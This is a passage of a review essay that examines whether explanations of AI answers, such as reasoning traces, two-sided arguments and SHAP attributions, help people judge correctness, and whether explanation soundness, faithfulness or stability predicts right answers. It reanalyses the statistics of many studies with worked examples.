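In the study by Palod and colleagues, false trust was highest with no explanation and lower in all four conditions with explanations. This contradicts their statement that reasoning traces and explanations written afterwards significantly increased false trust compared with no explanation. They attribute the high false trust without an explanation to participants' limited knowledge of the subjects. But they recruited everyone in the same way and assigned the conditions at random, so limited knowledge can't explain why false trust was lower with explanations.

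People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the arguments for and against, the summaries, or the traces than with no explanation. For the traces, the difference in wrong answers accepted was only 0.2 points. The paper, however, describes the arguments for and against as the only condition with both improvements.

The one-sided argument was the only explanation that raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers, the pattern the paper warns about. But acceptance rose by about 14 points for right answers and 4 points for wrong ones, so people were still somewhat more selective than they were without an explanation.

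People who saw arguments for and against an answer accepted the fewest wrong answers, and their judgements were about as accurate as those of people who saw traces. They did not do better simply by agreeing more, since they accepted 57.3% of all answers, the same share as people who saw no explanation. People who saw traces accepted 64.5%.

The one-sided argument was the most popular explanation but not the most useful. People found it helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer in 83% of cases, compared with 56.5% for the reasoning traces. A different model had written the argument from only the problem and the answer, with no information about how R1 had reached that answer.

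When people found a trace helpful, they accepted 86.7% of the answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they didn't, they accepted 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. An unhelpful trace might therefore be a useful warning. But people rated the trace after judging the answer, so some may have called it unhelpful because they had already decided the answer was wrong.

### How much 25 people per condition can show

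Each condition includes only about 100 judgements of right answers and 100 of wrong ones. People accepted 54.2% of wrong answers without an explanation (95% confidence interval 44.2 to 63.8) and 46.9% with arguments for and against (37.2 to 56.8). Accuracy was 7.3 points higher with these arguments than with no explanation, but the interval for that difference is −2.6 to 17.0. All of the differences in d′ could also be due to chance.

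Palod and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that allows for differences between people and between problems. In this analysis, arguments for and against led to significantly more accurate judgements than no explanation (p = 0.032) and significantly less acceptance of wrong answers than the one-sided argument (p = 0.017). But they report 15 such comparisons, and neither result would remain significant after the usual correction for that number. The statistical model's margins of error are also narrower than those from a simple comparison of the same counts, which is odd, because allowing for differences between people normally widens them.

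An experiment would need about 180 people per condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in acceptance of wrong answers from 54% to 47%, even if every judgement were independent. The safest reading of this experiment's data is that people who saw only the answer were close to guessing and that explanations may have helped a little. Accuracy was 59% across all four kinds of explanation combined and 53% without an explanation, a difference that could still be due to chance.

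The ranking also depends on half the answers being wrong. Suppose people behaved the same way with a model that was right 90% of the time. They would judge 72% of its answers correctly with traces and 71% with one-sided arguments, but only 66% with arguments for and against, because they would reject more of the right answers. Someone who accepted every answer would be correct 90% of the time. Arguments for and against would then be worth showing only if accepting a wrong answer did much more harm than rejecting a right one.

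### Earlier evidence on two-sided explanations

Bansal and colleagues tested two-sided explanations with larger groups and had less encouraging results. For the reviews, their explanations also highlighted words that supported the opposite label, which could help a reader who would otherwise see highlighted praise at the start and overlook the negative ending. Accuracy did not differ significantly between two-sided and one-sided explanations in any of the three tasks.

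They then tried showing the other side only when the AI's confidence was below a threshold. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their overall accuracy did not improve. The AI was still right about 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so people who became generally more doubtful would reject more right answers than wrong ones.

An argument against an answer is useful only if it identifies a real flaw. In an example from Palod and colleagues, R1 had solved an integral correctly, and the argument against its answer listed only possible mistakes, such as forgetting a factor of one half. A model can raise such objections to almost any answer. A more useful objection would point to a specific step that the reader could check.

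### When explanations help

Explanations are most likely to improve decisions when they make an answer much easier to check than to work out. The user must also know enough to check it. A doctor can follow a link to a treatment guideline and see whether it recommends the dose in the model's answer. A reasoning trace for a difficult integral also contains steps to check, but most high school graduates can't follow them.

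The check must also be worth the effort. The doctor will probably open the link if a wrong dose could kill the patient, but may stop opening links after 50 routine answers were all correct. Making the check quicker, for instance by linking to the exact sentence in the guideline, could help more than a fuller explanation.

When nobody can check the answer in time, a calibrated confidence score is a better starting point than an explanation. Adding explanations to the score didn't help in any of Bansal and colleagues' three tasks, so anyone who wants to add one should first show that it improves decisions. If the model is also clearly better than its users, overruling it will probably make decisions less accurate on average.

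The direct evidence that checking matters comes mainly from mazes and question-answering tasks. The same seems likely to hold for medical or lending decisions, but these experiments haven't tested this.

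## Does a good explanation mean that the answer is probably right?

When people can't check an answer themselves, they may judge it by its explanation. A diagnosis with a clear argument seems more likely to be right than one with a muddled argument. Researchers can test whether explanation quality predicts correctness by scoring many explanations and checking whether those for right answers score higher.

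### How to test an explanation score

A researcher first collects a few hundred predictions and scores the explanation of each, for example by whether it contains a false statement. The AUROC then measures how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. If the score has only two values, good and bad, the formula is simple:

AUROC = (share of right answers with good explanations + share of wrong answers with bad explanations) / 2

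Whoever scores the explanations should not know the right answers. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had seven language models look for errors in 82 physics solutions that ended in a wrong answer. The models reported an error 39 percentage points less often when the researchers presented the wrong answer as correct than when they gave no reference answer. In 177 cases, a model located the first error exactly without a reference answer. In 98 of those cases, the same model accepted the solution when the wrong answer was presented as correct.

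The reverse happened with 50 error-free solutions. When the researchers presented a wrong answer as correct, the models reported errors 58 percentage points more often than when they saw the true answer. In 83% of the new cases, they blamed a step in the middle of the solution. Similarly, a scorer who knows the right answer could find fault with any explanation that leads to a different answer, and the score would then seem to predict correctness very well.

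A score with an AUROC above 0.5 can still add nothing useful if the model's own confidence already contains the same information. In the invented example below, a model gives 100 answers with high confidence and 100 with low confidence.

| Model's confidence | Explanation | Answers | Right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | Sound | 80 | 72 (90%) |
| High | Unsound | 20 | 18 (90%) |
| Low | Sound | 40 | 20 (50%) |
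| Low | Unsound | 60 | 30 (50%) |

Overall, 77% of the answers with sound explanations are right, compared with 60% of the others, and the AUROC is about 0.60. But someone who already knows the model's confidence learns nothing more from the explanation about whether the answer is right. The same is true if the two groups are easy and hard questions, because models tend to do worse on hard questions and may also explain them worse.

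The researcher should therefore predict correctness twice, once from confidence and difficulty alone and once with the explanation score added. The score is useful if it improves the predictions on new cases. One measure of difficulty is the share of people or other models that answer a question correctly.

### Why confidence is hard to beat

A study of image classifiers shows that a sensible score can easily turn out to be redundant. In *When Does Perturbation Consistency Add Information Beyond Softmax Confidence?*, Kalita and Singh (2026) tested predictions rather than explanations. They altered each image slightly in six ways, such as rotating or blurring it, and scored how little the classifier's label and confidence changed. A prediction that changes little seems more dependable.

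In every family of models they tested, this score was worse on average than the classifier's confidence in the original image at detecting errors in ordinary images. For one common type of network, the score's AUROC was 0.057 lower (95% confidence interval 0.043 to 0.073), and it took 8 to 15 times as much computing.

Kalita and Singh prove a result that helps explain why. A classifier gives each possible label a number and chooses the label with the highest one. The margin is the gap between the two highest numbers. An alteration can change the label only if

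margin ≤ √2 × size of the change in the numbers

Labels therefore change mostly when the margin is small, and a small margin already means low confidence. The score could still add information beyond confidence if the numbers changed more for wrong predictions than for right ones with the same margin. But among images with similar margins, the size of the change predicted errors barely better than chance, with an AUROC of 0.515.

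The score did help when something had distorted the confidence. It beat the margin on images with added noise. It also distinguished deliberately manipulated images from ordinary ones with an AUROC of 0.83, compared with 0.37 for confidence. An explanation score might be useful in similar situations, but it has to pass the same comparison to justify the extra computing.

### Do false statements mark wrong answers?

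Soundness has the most obvious connection to correctness, since a false premise often leads to a false conclusion. An early test with language models found a strong link between the two. In *The Unreliability of Explanations in Few-shot Prompting for Textual Reasoning*, Ye and Durrett (2022) gave InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model, 250 questions about invented facts and 250 about encyclopedia passages mixed with misleading ones. In the first set, for example, the text said that Mary hangs out with Danielle and that Danielle is a student, and the model had to say who hangs out with a student.

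An explanation counted as factual if it agreed with the text. The percentages and AUROCs below follow from the paper's figures.

| Questions | Explanation written | Right answers when factual | Right answers when not factual | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented facts | Before the answer | 67% | 35% | 0.63 |
| Invented facts | After the answer | 93% | 14% | 0.90 |
| Passages | Before the answer | 76% | 6% | 0.74 |
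| Passages | After the answer | 73% | 12% | 0.76 |

On the passages, a false explanation was a much better sign of a wrong answer than a true one was of a right answer. This is probably because the explanation usually had to state the fact that the question asked for. In one example, the model's explanation said that a manga series had 64 chapters, a number from a misleading passage about another series, so its answer of 64 was almost certainly wrong too.

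Ye and Durrett also tested whether explanations added anything to the model's probabilities. As a rough automatic measure of factuality, they used the share of the explanation's words that appeared in the text. For the passages, they ranked the answers by confidence and averaged the accuracy as the system answered more of the questions, starting with the most confident answers. The average was 64.4% when they ranked by probability alone and 68.8% when they added the word overlap, although both figures varied by about 3 points between repetitions.

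On another task, the model judged whether one sentence followed from another. Adjusting its probabilities with 128 labelled examples gave an accuracy of 65.4%, and adding word overlap raised this to 68.5%. With only 32 examples, the overlap didn't help. The explanations therefore seem to have contained some extra information, but this result comes from a model that was often wrong, and counting overlapping words could partly detect its false statements.

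Right answers can also have unsound explanations. In *Hidden Flaws Behind Expert-Level Accuracy of Multimodal GPT-4 Vision in Medicine*, Jin, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that accepts images, 207 questions from a *New England Journal of Medicine* quiz. It answered 81.6% correctly, but physicians judged that 35.5% of those right answers had a flawed rationale, most often because the model had misread the image. For instance, it correctly diagnosed malignant syphilis but didn't recognise that two skin lesions seen from different angles had the same cause.

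About 60 of the 169 right answers (35.5%) had a flawed rationale, which limits how well flaws can predict wrong answers. How well they actually do also depends on how many of the wrong answers had flawed rationales. Even if all 38 did, the AUROC would be only 0.82, and 61% of the answers with flawed rationales (60 of 98) would still be right. A doctor who rejected every answer with a flawed rationale would therefore reject more right answers than wrong ones.

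The physicians who made these judgements knew the official answers, which may have made them more lenient towards rationales that led to the right diagnosis. They also disagreed fairly often. On 34 questions that two physicians assessed, their agreement about image descriptions was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

More recently, Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 physics problems in numbered steps. The problems came from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions. Physicists and language models then looked for the first false step in each solution, and the lead author settled disagreements.

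| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| No false step | 130 | 0 |
| At least one false step | 24 | 83 |

Every solution without a false step was right, compared with 22% of the others, which gives an AUROC of 0.92. A perfect check of the steps could achieve this, but users can't expect to match it, because the assessors had access to the right answers. It is also almost a logical necessity that solutions without a false step are right, since steps that are all true shouldn't lead to a false answer.

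Checkers do much worse without a reference answer. Yeadon and colleagues had eight language models judge the solutions without one. On average, the models reported errors in about 65% of the solutions with wrong answers and 37% of those with right answers (calculated from the published rates). Using these reports to predict which answers are wrong gives an AUROC of about 0.64.

The checkers varied widely around this average. The best, Anthropic's Fable 5, had an AUROC of 0.90 at detecting whether a solution contained any error, while DeepSeek V4 Flash reported errors in nearly every solution and did slightly worse than chance. A strong checker may succeed by solving the problem itself instead of finding a flaw in the argument. A researcher could test this by showing the checker only the question and the final answer. If it detects wrong answers just as well, the explanation didn't help it.

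The 24 right answers with a false step also show that some errors matter more than others. In eight, the model later corrected the error or abandoned the attempt that contained it. In seven, the error was in a side remark, and in another seven it was a slip in calculation that didn't affect the answer. Only two solutions reached the right answer by an argument that failed. In one, the question was whether a mute on a violin's bridge raises or lowers a certain resonance frequency. The model said "lowers" because the amplitude falls. That is the wrong reason, but the answer is right because the frequency falls too.

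A score that ignored errors the answer doesn't depend on would therefore give fewer false alarms, but it would be harder to apply because even locating the first error is difficult. The physicists and the language models agreed on whether a solution had an error 79% of the time, but when both identified a first wrong step, they chose the same one only 51% of the time.

### Are answers with faithful explanations more often right?

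There is less reason to expect a link between faithfulness and correctness, because an explanation can be faithful to bad reasoning. Shen, Wang and colleagues (2025) nevertheless found one in *FAITHCOT-BENCH*. They collected reasoning traces from four language models, including GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, on questions about logic, mathematics, biology and common misconceptions. Two experts labelled each trace faithful or unfaithful.

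| Reasoning trace | Right answers | Wrong answers | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 605 | 189 | 76% |
| Unfaithful | 185 | 204 | 48% |

Of the 790 right answers, 605 had faithful traces, and of the 393 wrong answers, 204 had unfaithful ones. Hence

AUROC = (605 / 790 + 204 / 393) / 2 = (0.766 + 0.519) / 2 ≈ 0.64

This link is modest. The experts judged only the text and ran no experiments on the models, so their labels reflect how faithful a trace looks. The most common sign of unfaithfulness, at 24%, was a skipped step. A trace with a missing step is a poor argument, but it may still be faithful, because the model may have skipped that step in its actual reasoning too. The link may therefore be partly between correctness and sound argument rather than faithfulness.

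Difficulty could also explain some of the gap. On the logic questions, 18% of the traces were unfaithful for easy questions and 38% for hard ones. Suppose half the questions were easy, and the models answered 90% of the easy ones and 45% of the hard ones correctly. Even if faithfulness had nothing to do with correctness among questions of the same difficulty, answers with faithful traces would be right 71% of the time and answers with unfaithful traces 59%. Combining four models of different ability could widen the gap in the same way.

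Using this signal on new answers would require an automatic judge, since two experts can't read every trace. Shen and colleagues compared eleven methods, and the best was usually a language model that judged the whole trace. They scored it by F1, which is high only if the judge finds most of the unfaithful traces and raises few false alarms. Its F1 was 68 to 79 for traces from the small model Llama 3.1, but 42 to 55 for those from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

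Shen and colleagues infer that stronger models write more convincing but misleading traces. But F1 also tends to fall when unfaithful traces are rarer, as they were for Gemini. Random labels also scored lower on Gemini's traces (14 to 35) than on Llama's (35 to 44). Either way, errors by the judge would probably further weaken the link with correctness.

### When faithfulness goes with certainty but not with correctness

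Liu, Zhang and Lei (2026), in *Reasoning in Two Dimensions*, measured faithfulness from the model's behaviour instead of the text alone. They first had a language model identify which earlier steps in a trace the final answer logically needs. Then they measured how much the tested model's prediction of the answer depended on those steps, and how much it depended on the rest of the trace:

unfaithfulness = dependence on other steps / (dependence on needed steps + dependence on other steps)

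If the model's answer depends three times as much on the needed steps as on the others, its unfaithfulness is 0.25. On a set of mathematics problems, unfaithfulness rose from 0.031 to 0.050 when the researchers secretly told a model that an expert endorsed its answer.

The next table shows results for the largest of the paper's five models, Qwen3-30B, on two sets of mathematics problems and one set of questions that require combining facts. The correlation is between unfaithfulness and the model's uncertainty about its answer. The AUROCs, converted from another statistic in the paper, show how well faithfulness identifies right answers. The last column uses the same measure for all the steps in the trace together.

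| Questions | Correlation with uncertainty | AUROC, final answer | AUROC, whole trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| Omni-MATH-2 | 0.80 | 0.44 | 0.57 |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 0.60 | 0.63 | 0.41 |

All five models were clearly less certain of unfaithful answers on all three sets of questions. But faithfulness had no consistent link with correctness. For the final answer in both sets of mathematics problems, the AUROC was below 0.5, which means that right answers tended to be less faithful than wrong ones.

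Two things could explain why unfaithful answers are uncertain but not more often wrong. First, part of the link between unfaithfulness and uncertainty could come from how unfaithfulness is measured. If a model's confidence in its answer is already high, removing the unneeded steps can hardly change its prediction, so measured unfaithfulness will be low. Second, unfaithfulness and error can both be correlated with uncertainty without being correlated with each other.

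In the same model, wrong answers depended more on the needed steps than right answers did, with AUROCs for identifying wrong answers of 0.76, 0.63 and 0.71. This result is harder to reconcile with the idea that faithful reasoning is a sign that the answer is right. The pattern was weaker in the other models. A plausible reason for it is question difficulty. A model can often predict the answer to an easy question without using its own reasoning, but on a hard question it needs the steps and is also more likely to be wrong.

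Liu and colleagues' results are compatible with the AUROC of 0.64 from the experts' labels. The experts could see skipped steps and contradictions, and these faults may well be more common when the answer is wrong, even if the answer's dependence on the needed steps is unrelated to whether it is right. For judging a particular answer, a trace's visible faults are therefore a more promising sign than its measured faithfulness.

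### Do explanations agree more often when the answer is right?

If a model explains the same answer differently each time, it may be making the explanations up, and the answer may be a guess. Tanneru, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Quantifying Uncertainty in Natural Language Explanations of Large Language Models*, tested this with arithmetic word problems and common-knowledge questions. They either reworded each question ten times or had the model answer it five times with some randomness. Then they measured how many steps in the new explanations matched a step in the original.

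They report that explanations of right answers agreed more, but their statistical tests only partly support this. For GPT-3.5, none of the ten comparisons between right and wrong answers was significant at the 5% level. For InstructGPT, four of the ten were, all on arithmetic problems. With 100 questions in each set, the tests could have missed a moderate difference. Asking the models how confident they were in their explanations was no better, since their average stated confidence was about 94%, which leaves little room to distinguish good explanations from bad ones.

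Agreement between explanations is also hard to separate from agreement between answers. If a model answers 28 peaches four times and 6 peaches once, the explanation for 6 will probably differ from the others because it leads to a different answer. Counting the answers would have revealed the uncertainty. A fairer test would use only questions where the model gives the same answer every time, and measure whether the explanations still differ more when that answer is wrong.

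Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, did compare their score with answer counts and with the model's probabilities. Their method has the model write five explanations for a multiple-choice question, then rate how likely it is that each explanation follows from the question. These ratings, divided by their total, become weights:

confidence in an answer = sum of (weight of each explanation × probability of the answer given that explanation)

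Suppose a model writes three explanations and rates them 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3. The weights are then 0.50, 0.33 and 0.17. If the probability of answer B is 90% given the first explanation, 80% given the second and 20% given the third, the confidence in B is 75%.

The table shows how well different scores distinguished right answers from wrong ones, averaged over five sets of questions, including medicine and law.

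| Score | AUROC, GPT-3.5 Turbo | AUROC, GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence that the model states in words | 0.610 | 0.671 |
| Probability that the model gives its answer | 0.742 | 0.797 |
| Agreement between repeated answers | 0.789 | 0.801 |
| Stable explanations | 0.800 | 0.859 |

For GPT-4 Turbo, the explanations clearly improved on both the model's probability and the agreement between its answers. The gain was largest on questions about common misconceptions, where the AUROC rose from 0.794 with agreement to 0.948 with the explanations. For GPT-3.5 Turbo, the average gain over agreement was only 0.011, and agreement did better on the physics questions.

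However, the quality of the explanations contributed little to the gain. When Becker and Soatto gave all the explanations equal weight, GPT-3.5 Turbo averaged 0.805, compared with 0.811 when they used the ratings. The gain came mainly from seeing which answers the various explanations led to. This is a finer measure of the model's uncertainty, and a user can't get it by judging the quality of a single explanation.

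### Heat maps in the right place

For medical images, a heat map can be scored by how well it overlaps with the region that shows the disease. In *Benchmarking saliency methods for chest X-ray interpretation*, Saporta and colleagues (2022) found that this overlap rose with the model's confidence. So the overlap may mostly repeat the information in the confidence score, as in the invented table of sound and unsound explanations. To find out whether it adds anything, one would have to compare the overlap for right and wrong predictions made with the same confidence.

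Doctors also can't use the overlap to check a new prediction, because someone has to outline the diseased region first, and a radiologist who can do that already knows whether the patient is ill. A healthy patient has no such region. For new patients, a hospital could only use a cruder score, such as the share of the heat map that lies inside the lungs. This score would detect a map that marks the metal token but would miss a classifier that mistakes a shadow in the lung for pneumonia.

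### Confident errors

The most dangerous mistakes are those the model makes with high confidence, because a confidence score doesn't reveal them. An explanation score would be most valuable for detecting these mistakes, but all the scores discussed so far can fail on them.

Suppose a language model has learned that the daily limit for a drug is 40 mg, when it is really 20 mg. A doctor asks whether 30 mg is safe, and the model confidently says yes because 30 is below 40. The argument is valid and has only one false premise. A checker that has learned the same wrong limit will accept it. The explanation is also faithful, because the model did compare 30 with 40. If the doctor repeats or rewords the question, the model will give the same limit, so its explanations will agree.

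The same problem appears in images. Kalita and Singh found that, among high-confidence predictions, checking whether the label survived small changes to the image was close to useless for detecting errors. Some retinal scan classifiers made many mistakes that stayed the same when the images changed slightly. A heat map can also fail to reveal an error if a classifier confidently mistakes a harmless shadow for pneumonia and the map marks exactly that shadow.

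These scores can detect guessing, or reasoning that contradicts itself or the text the model was given, but detecting a consistent false belief requires outside information. In the drug example, a reader could find the error by following a link to the official dosage guidelines, but not by analyzing the explanation more carefully.

A researcher should therefore also calculate the AUROC for confident answers alone. This takes a lot of data. If a model gives 600 answers with at least 90% confidence and 95% of them are right, only 30 are wrong. An AUROC of 0.60 would then have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.5 to 0.7, so the score might be no better than guessing. Narrowing the interval to about 0.05 on either side would take around 150 confident errors, which would require about 3,000 confident answers.

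## Do more accurate models give better and more stable explanations?

People can learn little about whether a prediction is right from its explanation, but explanations might still help them choose between models. If accurate models usually gave faithful explanations, a hospital could buy the most accurate classifier and expect its explanations to be faithful. A hospital that couldn't measure accuracy, because diagnoses take years to confirm, could judge a classifier by its explanations instead.

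### Reasoning that governs the answer

In *RFEval*, Han, Lee and Do (2026) compared accuracy and faithfulness across 12 open-weight reasoning models and seven kinds of task, including mathematics, programming and law. For each of 7,186 problems, they had OpenAI's o3 write a plausible argument with a subtle flaw that led to a wrong answer. They then ran each model twice, once normally and once with the flawed argument at the start of its reasoning, as if the model had written it.

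Suppose a model normally reasons towards answer A and gives answer A, while the inserted argument favours B. Its reasoning counts as faithful on this problem if it meets two conditions:

- **Consistency:** In both runs, the reasoning and the answer support the same option, or the model states what was wrong with the earlier reasoning before it changes course.
- **Influence:** The inserted argument changes which option the model's own reasoning or its answer supports.

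If a model continues the argument for B, it is faithful but wrong if it answers B, and right but unfaithful if it then answers A without comment. Han and colleagues left out problems where the inserted argument supported the model's original answer, because they expected no change there.

The models were faithful on 50.3% of the remaining problems. Rates ranged by model from 26.1% for Magistral-Small to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, and by subject from 24.2% on programming to 70.2% on law. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to correct an error in mathematics or code to finish the problem, and often does so without saying so.

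Under the second condition, a model that points out the flaw and returns to answer A fails by the paper's formula, because neither its reasoning nor its answer differs from the first run. Yet this may be the best possible response, and good models may give it more often. However, inconsistency was a more common reason for failure than lack of influence, so such responses can't explain most of the unfaithful cases.

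Han and colleagues plotted accuracy against faithfulness for each combination of model and task and found a slight overall trend. When they held the model and the task fixed, no clear trend remained. The correlation was 0.09 (95% confidence interval −0.14 to 0.31), so a modest link is still possible, but even a correlation of 0.31 would leave about 90% of the variation in faithfulness unexplained.

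A poor model need not, in principle, be hard to explain. *Evolving Explanations* (2026) describes a test with formulas that a program had fitted to data. Some of the formulas accounted for as little as 12% of the variation in the data, but 90% of the attempts to explain the formulas in words produced a faithful description.

### How pooling can create a false link

In the invented example below, two models each answer legal questions and write programs.

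| Model and task | Accuracy | Faithful reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Model A, law | 90% | 72% |
| Model B, law | 80% | 68% |
| Model A, programming | 50% | 28% |
| Model B, programming | 40% | 32% |

Across the four rows, the correlation between accuracy and faithfulness is 0.97, almost entirely because both models are more accurate and more faithful on law than on programming. Model A is more accurate than model B on both tasks, but it is 4 points more faithful on law and 4 points less faithful on programming. After subtracting each task's averages, the correlation is exactly zero.

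Real tasks differ by this much. In *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026), one attribution method scored 0.63 for faithfulness, where 1 is perfect, on models that predicted California house prices and 0.29 on models that predicted wine quality. Pooling the two data sets would mix this difference between tasks into any comparison of faithfulness with accuracy.

Pooling different models can mislead in the same way. Han and colleagues found that faithfulness fell in two small models when their developers added reinforcement learning after training on worked examples, from 60.1% to 46.3% for MiMo-7B and from 61.4% to 50.9% for Olmo-3-7B. This kind of training mainly rewards correct final answers, so it could raise accuracy while lowering faithfulness. In a pool with many such models, the more accurate ones might be less faithful even if accuracy itself had no effect.

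To remove both kinds of difference, a researcher can fit the equation

faithfulness = model effect + task effect + b × accuracy + error

Here b measures whether models are unusually faithful on the tasks where they are unusually accurate. The hospital wants to compare whole models, which b doesn't quite do, because the model effect absorbs each model's average faithfulness. A comparison of the models' averages would have only 12 data points.

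Comparing models from the same family gives a rough check, since the larger ones are usually more accurate. Faithfulness rose from 42.0% for Qwen3-8B to 73.3% for Qwen3-32B, but fell from 32.1% for gpt-oss-20b to 27.5% for gpt-oss-120b. Part of the rise comes from a single task on which Qwen3-8B often wrote no reasoning, and without that task its faithfulness is about 49%. These pairs don't suggest that a hospital could count on a more accurate model being more faithful.

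### Are the explanations of accurate models more stable?

In *Are machine learning interpretations reliable?*, Gan, Zikry and Allen (2025) studied global feature importance, which ranks features by how much they matter to a model across a whole data set. They used only data in tables, such as records of bicycle rentals or genes. They randomly split each data set into training and test cases 100 times, trained a model each time, and checked whether the rankings agreed.

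One of their measures is average overlap, which gives more weight to the top of the list:

average overlap = average, over d = 1 to k, of (features that both top-d lists contain / d)

Suppose one ranking begins with income, debt and age, and another with debt, income and occupation. Their first features differ, their first two are the same in a different order, and their first three have two in common. The average overlap is the mean of these shared fractions, (0 + 1 + 0.67) / 3 ≈ 0.56. Identical lists would score 1.

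The rankings were often unstable, and less stable than the models' predictions. On one set of genetic data, the best method had an average overlap above 0.9 and all the others were below 0.3. No method was the most stable in every case.

Gan and colleagues then checked whether the more accurate methods within each data set had more stable rankings. Most of the fitted lines were flat, and only two data sets showed a significant link between accuracy and stability. In one of these, the link arose because neural networks scored almost zero on both measures. The researchers also checked whether each method was more stable on the data sets where it was more accurate, but found no significant link for any method after correcting for multiple tests.

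They conclude that accuracy and stability are not associated, but the evidence is somewhat weaker than that. Accuracy was similar across methods on most data sets, partly because several methods explained the same kind of neural network, so a link would have been hard to detect. Each method also had only 13 data sets for classification and 13 for predicting numbers. With 13 points, a correlation has to exceed about 0.55 to be significant, even before correcting for multiple tests. The results do show that high accuracy doesn't guarantee a stable ranking.

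### Equally accurate models with different reasons

Suppose a bank's records include income and tax paid, which contain nearly the same information. One model might use income and another tax paid. Both would be equally accurate, but faithful explanations of them would differ. Researchers call a collection of models with nearly the best possible accuracy a Rashomon set. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) points out that even a perfectly faithful explanation describes only one arbitrary member of this set.

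Many studies of such disagreements use SHAP, a common way to estimate Shapley values. For example, a model's average estimate of default risk might be 20%, rising to 50% when only an applicant's income is known, 40% when only their debt is known, and 80% when both are known. Income adds 30 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its SHAP value is the average, 35. Debt adds 20 points if it comes first and 30 if it comes second, so its value is 25. The two values add up to the full rise of 60 points.

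Thackshanaramana (2026), in *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, compared SHAP's feature rankings for five models on 24 data sets. Four models combined many decision trees, and the fifth was logistic regression, a linear model that adds up weighted features. The study used only cases where all five made the same prediction, which were 68% of cases on average. It measured the similarity of two rankings by their rank correlation, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. The correlation was below 0.5 in 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons.

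The next table comes from a further comparison that included neural networks.

| Models compared | Average rank correlation | Comparisons below 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Linear with linear | 0.83 | 6.7% |
| Tree with tree | 0.72 | 10.0% |
| Neural with neural | 0.55 | 34.4% |
| Linear with tree | 0.53 | 40.1% |
| Linear with neural | 0.51 | 46.9% |
| Tree with neural | 0.51 | 48.8% |

Thackshanaramana argues that the type of model causes the disagreement. In a linear model, a feature's SHAP value is its weight multiplied by how far the feature is from its average, so the value for education can't depend on experience. A tree can learn that education matters more for experienced workers, and its SHAP values will reflect this. More data would not remove the difference.

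This explanation is convincing for trees and linear models, but neural networks disagreed with each other almost as often as linear models did with trees. Thackshanaramana acknowledges this limitation. The paper's central experiment is also less decisive than it seems. It compared pairs of XGBoost models, a type of tree model, that differed only in their random seed, and found a rank correlation of exactly 1. With XGBoost's default settings, the seed has no effect, so the experiment probably compared each model with an identical copy.

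For defendants whom both models classified as likely to reoffend, the explanations listed previous convictions as the main factor for XGBoost and age for logistic regression. This difference can have serious consequences for defendants. They can't change either factor, but their lawyers might object to one and not the other.

*The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026) warns that low agreement between rankings doesn't prove that two models work differently, because a feature attribution is only indirect evidence of how a model works. The models also differed in accuracy, with the tree models averaging 81.8% to 82.7% and logistic regression 79.2%.

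### A score for agreement between models

Thackshanaramana proposes a score, R(x), that shows how far the explanation of a particular case depends on the choice of model:

R(x) = average rank correlation over all pairs of models that make the same prediction

If three models have rank correlations of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.4 with each other, R(x) is 0.6. To test the score, Thackshanaramana calculated it from four models and checked whether the fifth model's explanation agreed with theirs. It agreed in 89.2% of cases where R(x) was above 0.7, but in only 34.1% of those where it was below 0.5.

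The paper describes the score as a heuristic because the same data were used to set and test its thresholds of 0.5 and 0.7. A bank would have to check the thresholds on its own applicants, and it would need several trained models to calculate the score. With those models, it could still use a low score as a warning against telling an applicant that one factor was the reason for its decision.

A prediction can be wrong even when R(x) is high. Five models trained on the same X-rays can all respond to the metal token. Their explanations would then match, but their predictions would still be wrong at another hospital.

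### When one model gives different reasons

Explanations can change even if the model stays the same. To calculate what a model would predict without knowing an applicant's debt, SHAP replaces that debt with the debts of other people in a background sample. A different random sample can change the SHAP values.

*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (Hwang, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from German credit data, in which a model confidently predicts that an applicant is a bad risk. Two runs of SHAP on this same prediction produce lists of top factors with nothing in common. The first list contains the amount of credit, existing credit lines and the length of the loan. The second contains savings, the state of the applicant's current account and credit history.

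Hwang and colleagues ran SHAP five times for each case, with 100 background cases per run, on four data sets. How often the top feature changed depended on the data set. For one neural network, the same feature ranked first in about 96% to 97% of runs on the two smaller data sets. On the data set covering 45,000 borrowers, the same feature ranked first in only 70% of runs, and two runs on the same case had different top features 43% of the time.

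The choice of measure also mattered. The distance between the numerical values almost never exceeded the paper's benchmark for substantial disagreement, but the top three features changed by more than their own benchmark in up to 49% of comparisons on the borrower data. A tiny change can reverse the order of two features with values of 0.101 and 0.100. A bank that sends applicants only the top reasons should therefore test the stability of the list rather than the numbers.

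A confident prediction can still have an unstable explanation. Hwang and colleagues compared predictions with a probability of at least 90% or at most 10% with those between 40% and 60%. Explanations were generally less stable for the uncertain predictions, but they could also vary a lot for the confident ones. On the borrower data, explanations of confident predictions were less stable than those of uncertain ones for several types of model, possibly because many features make small, nearly equal contributions to the confident predictions. A bank therefore still needs to test the stability of explanations for applicants whom the model confidently rejects.

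### Stable explanations can be useless

Hwang and colleagues also tested replacing SHAP's random background sample with a summary of the whole data set to make the explanations more stable. Repeated runs then agreed much better. But for a decision tree on the borrower data, the top three features differed by more than the benchmark from those calculated with the full data set in 89% of comparisons, compared with 6% for random samples. The summary changes what SHAP calculates, so these differences aren't strictly errors, but a bank that wanted the full-data explanation would get further from it by choosing the summary for its stability.

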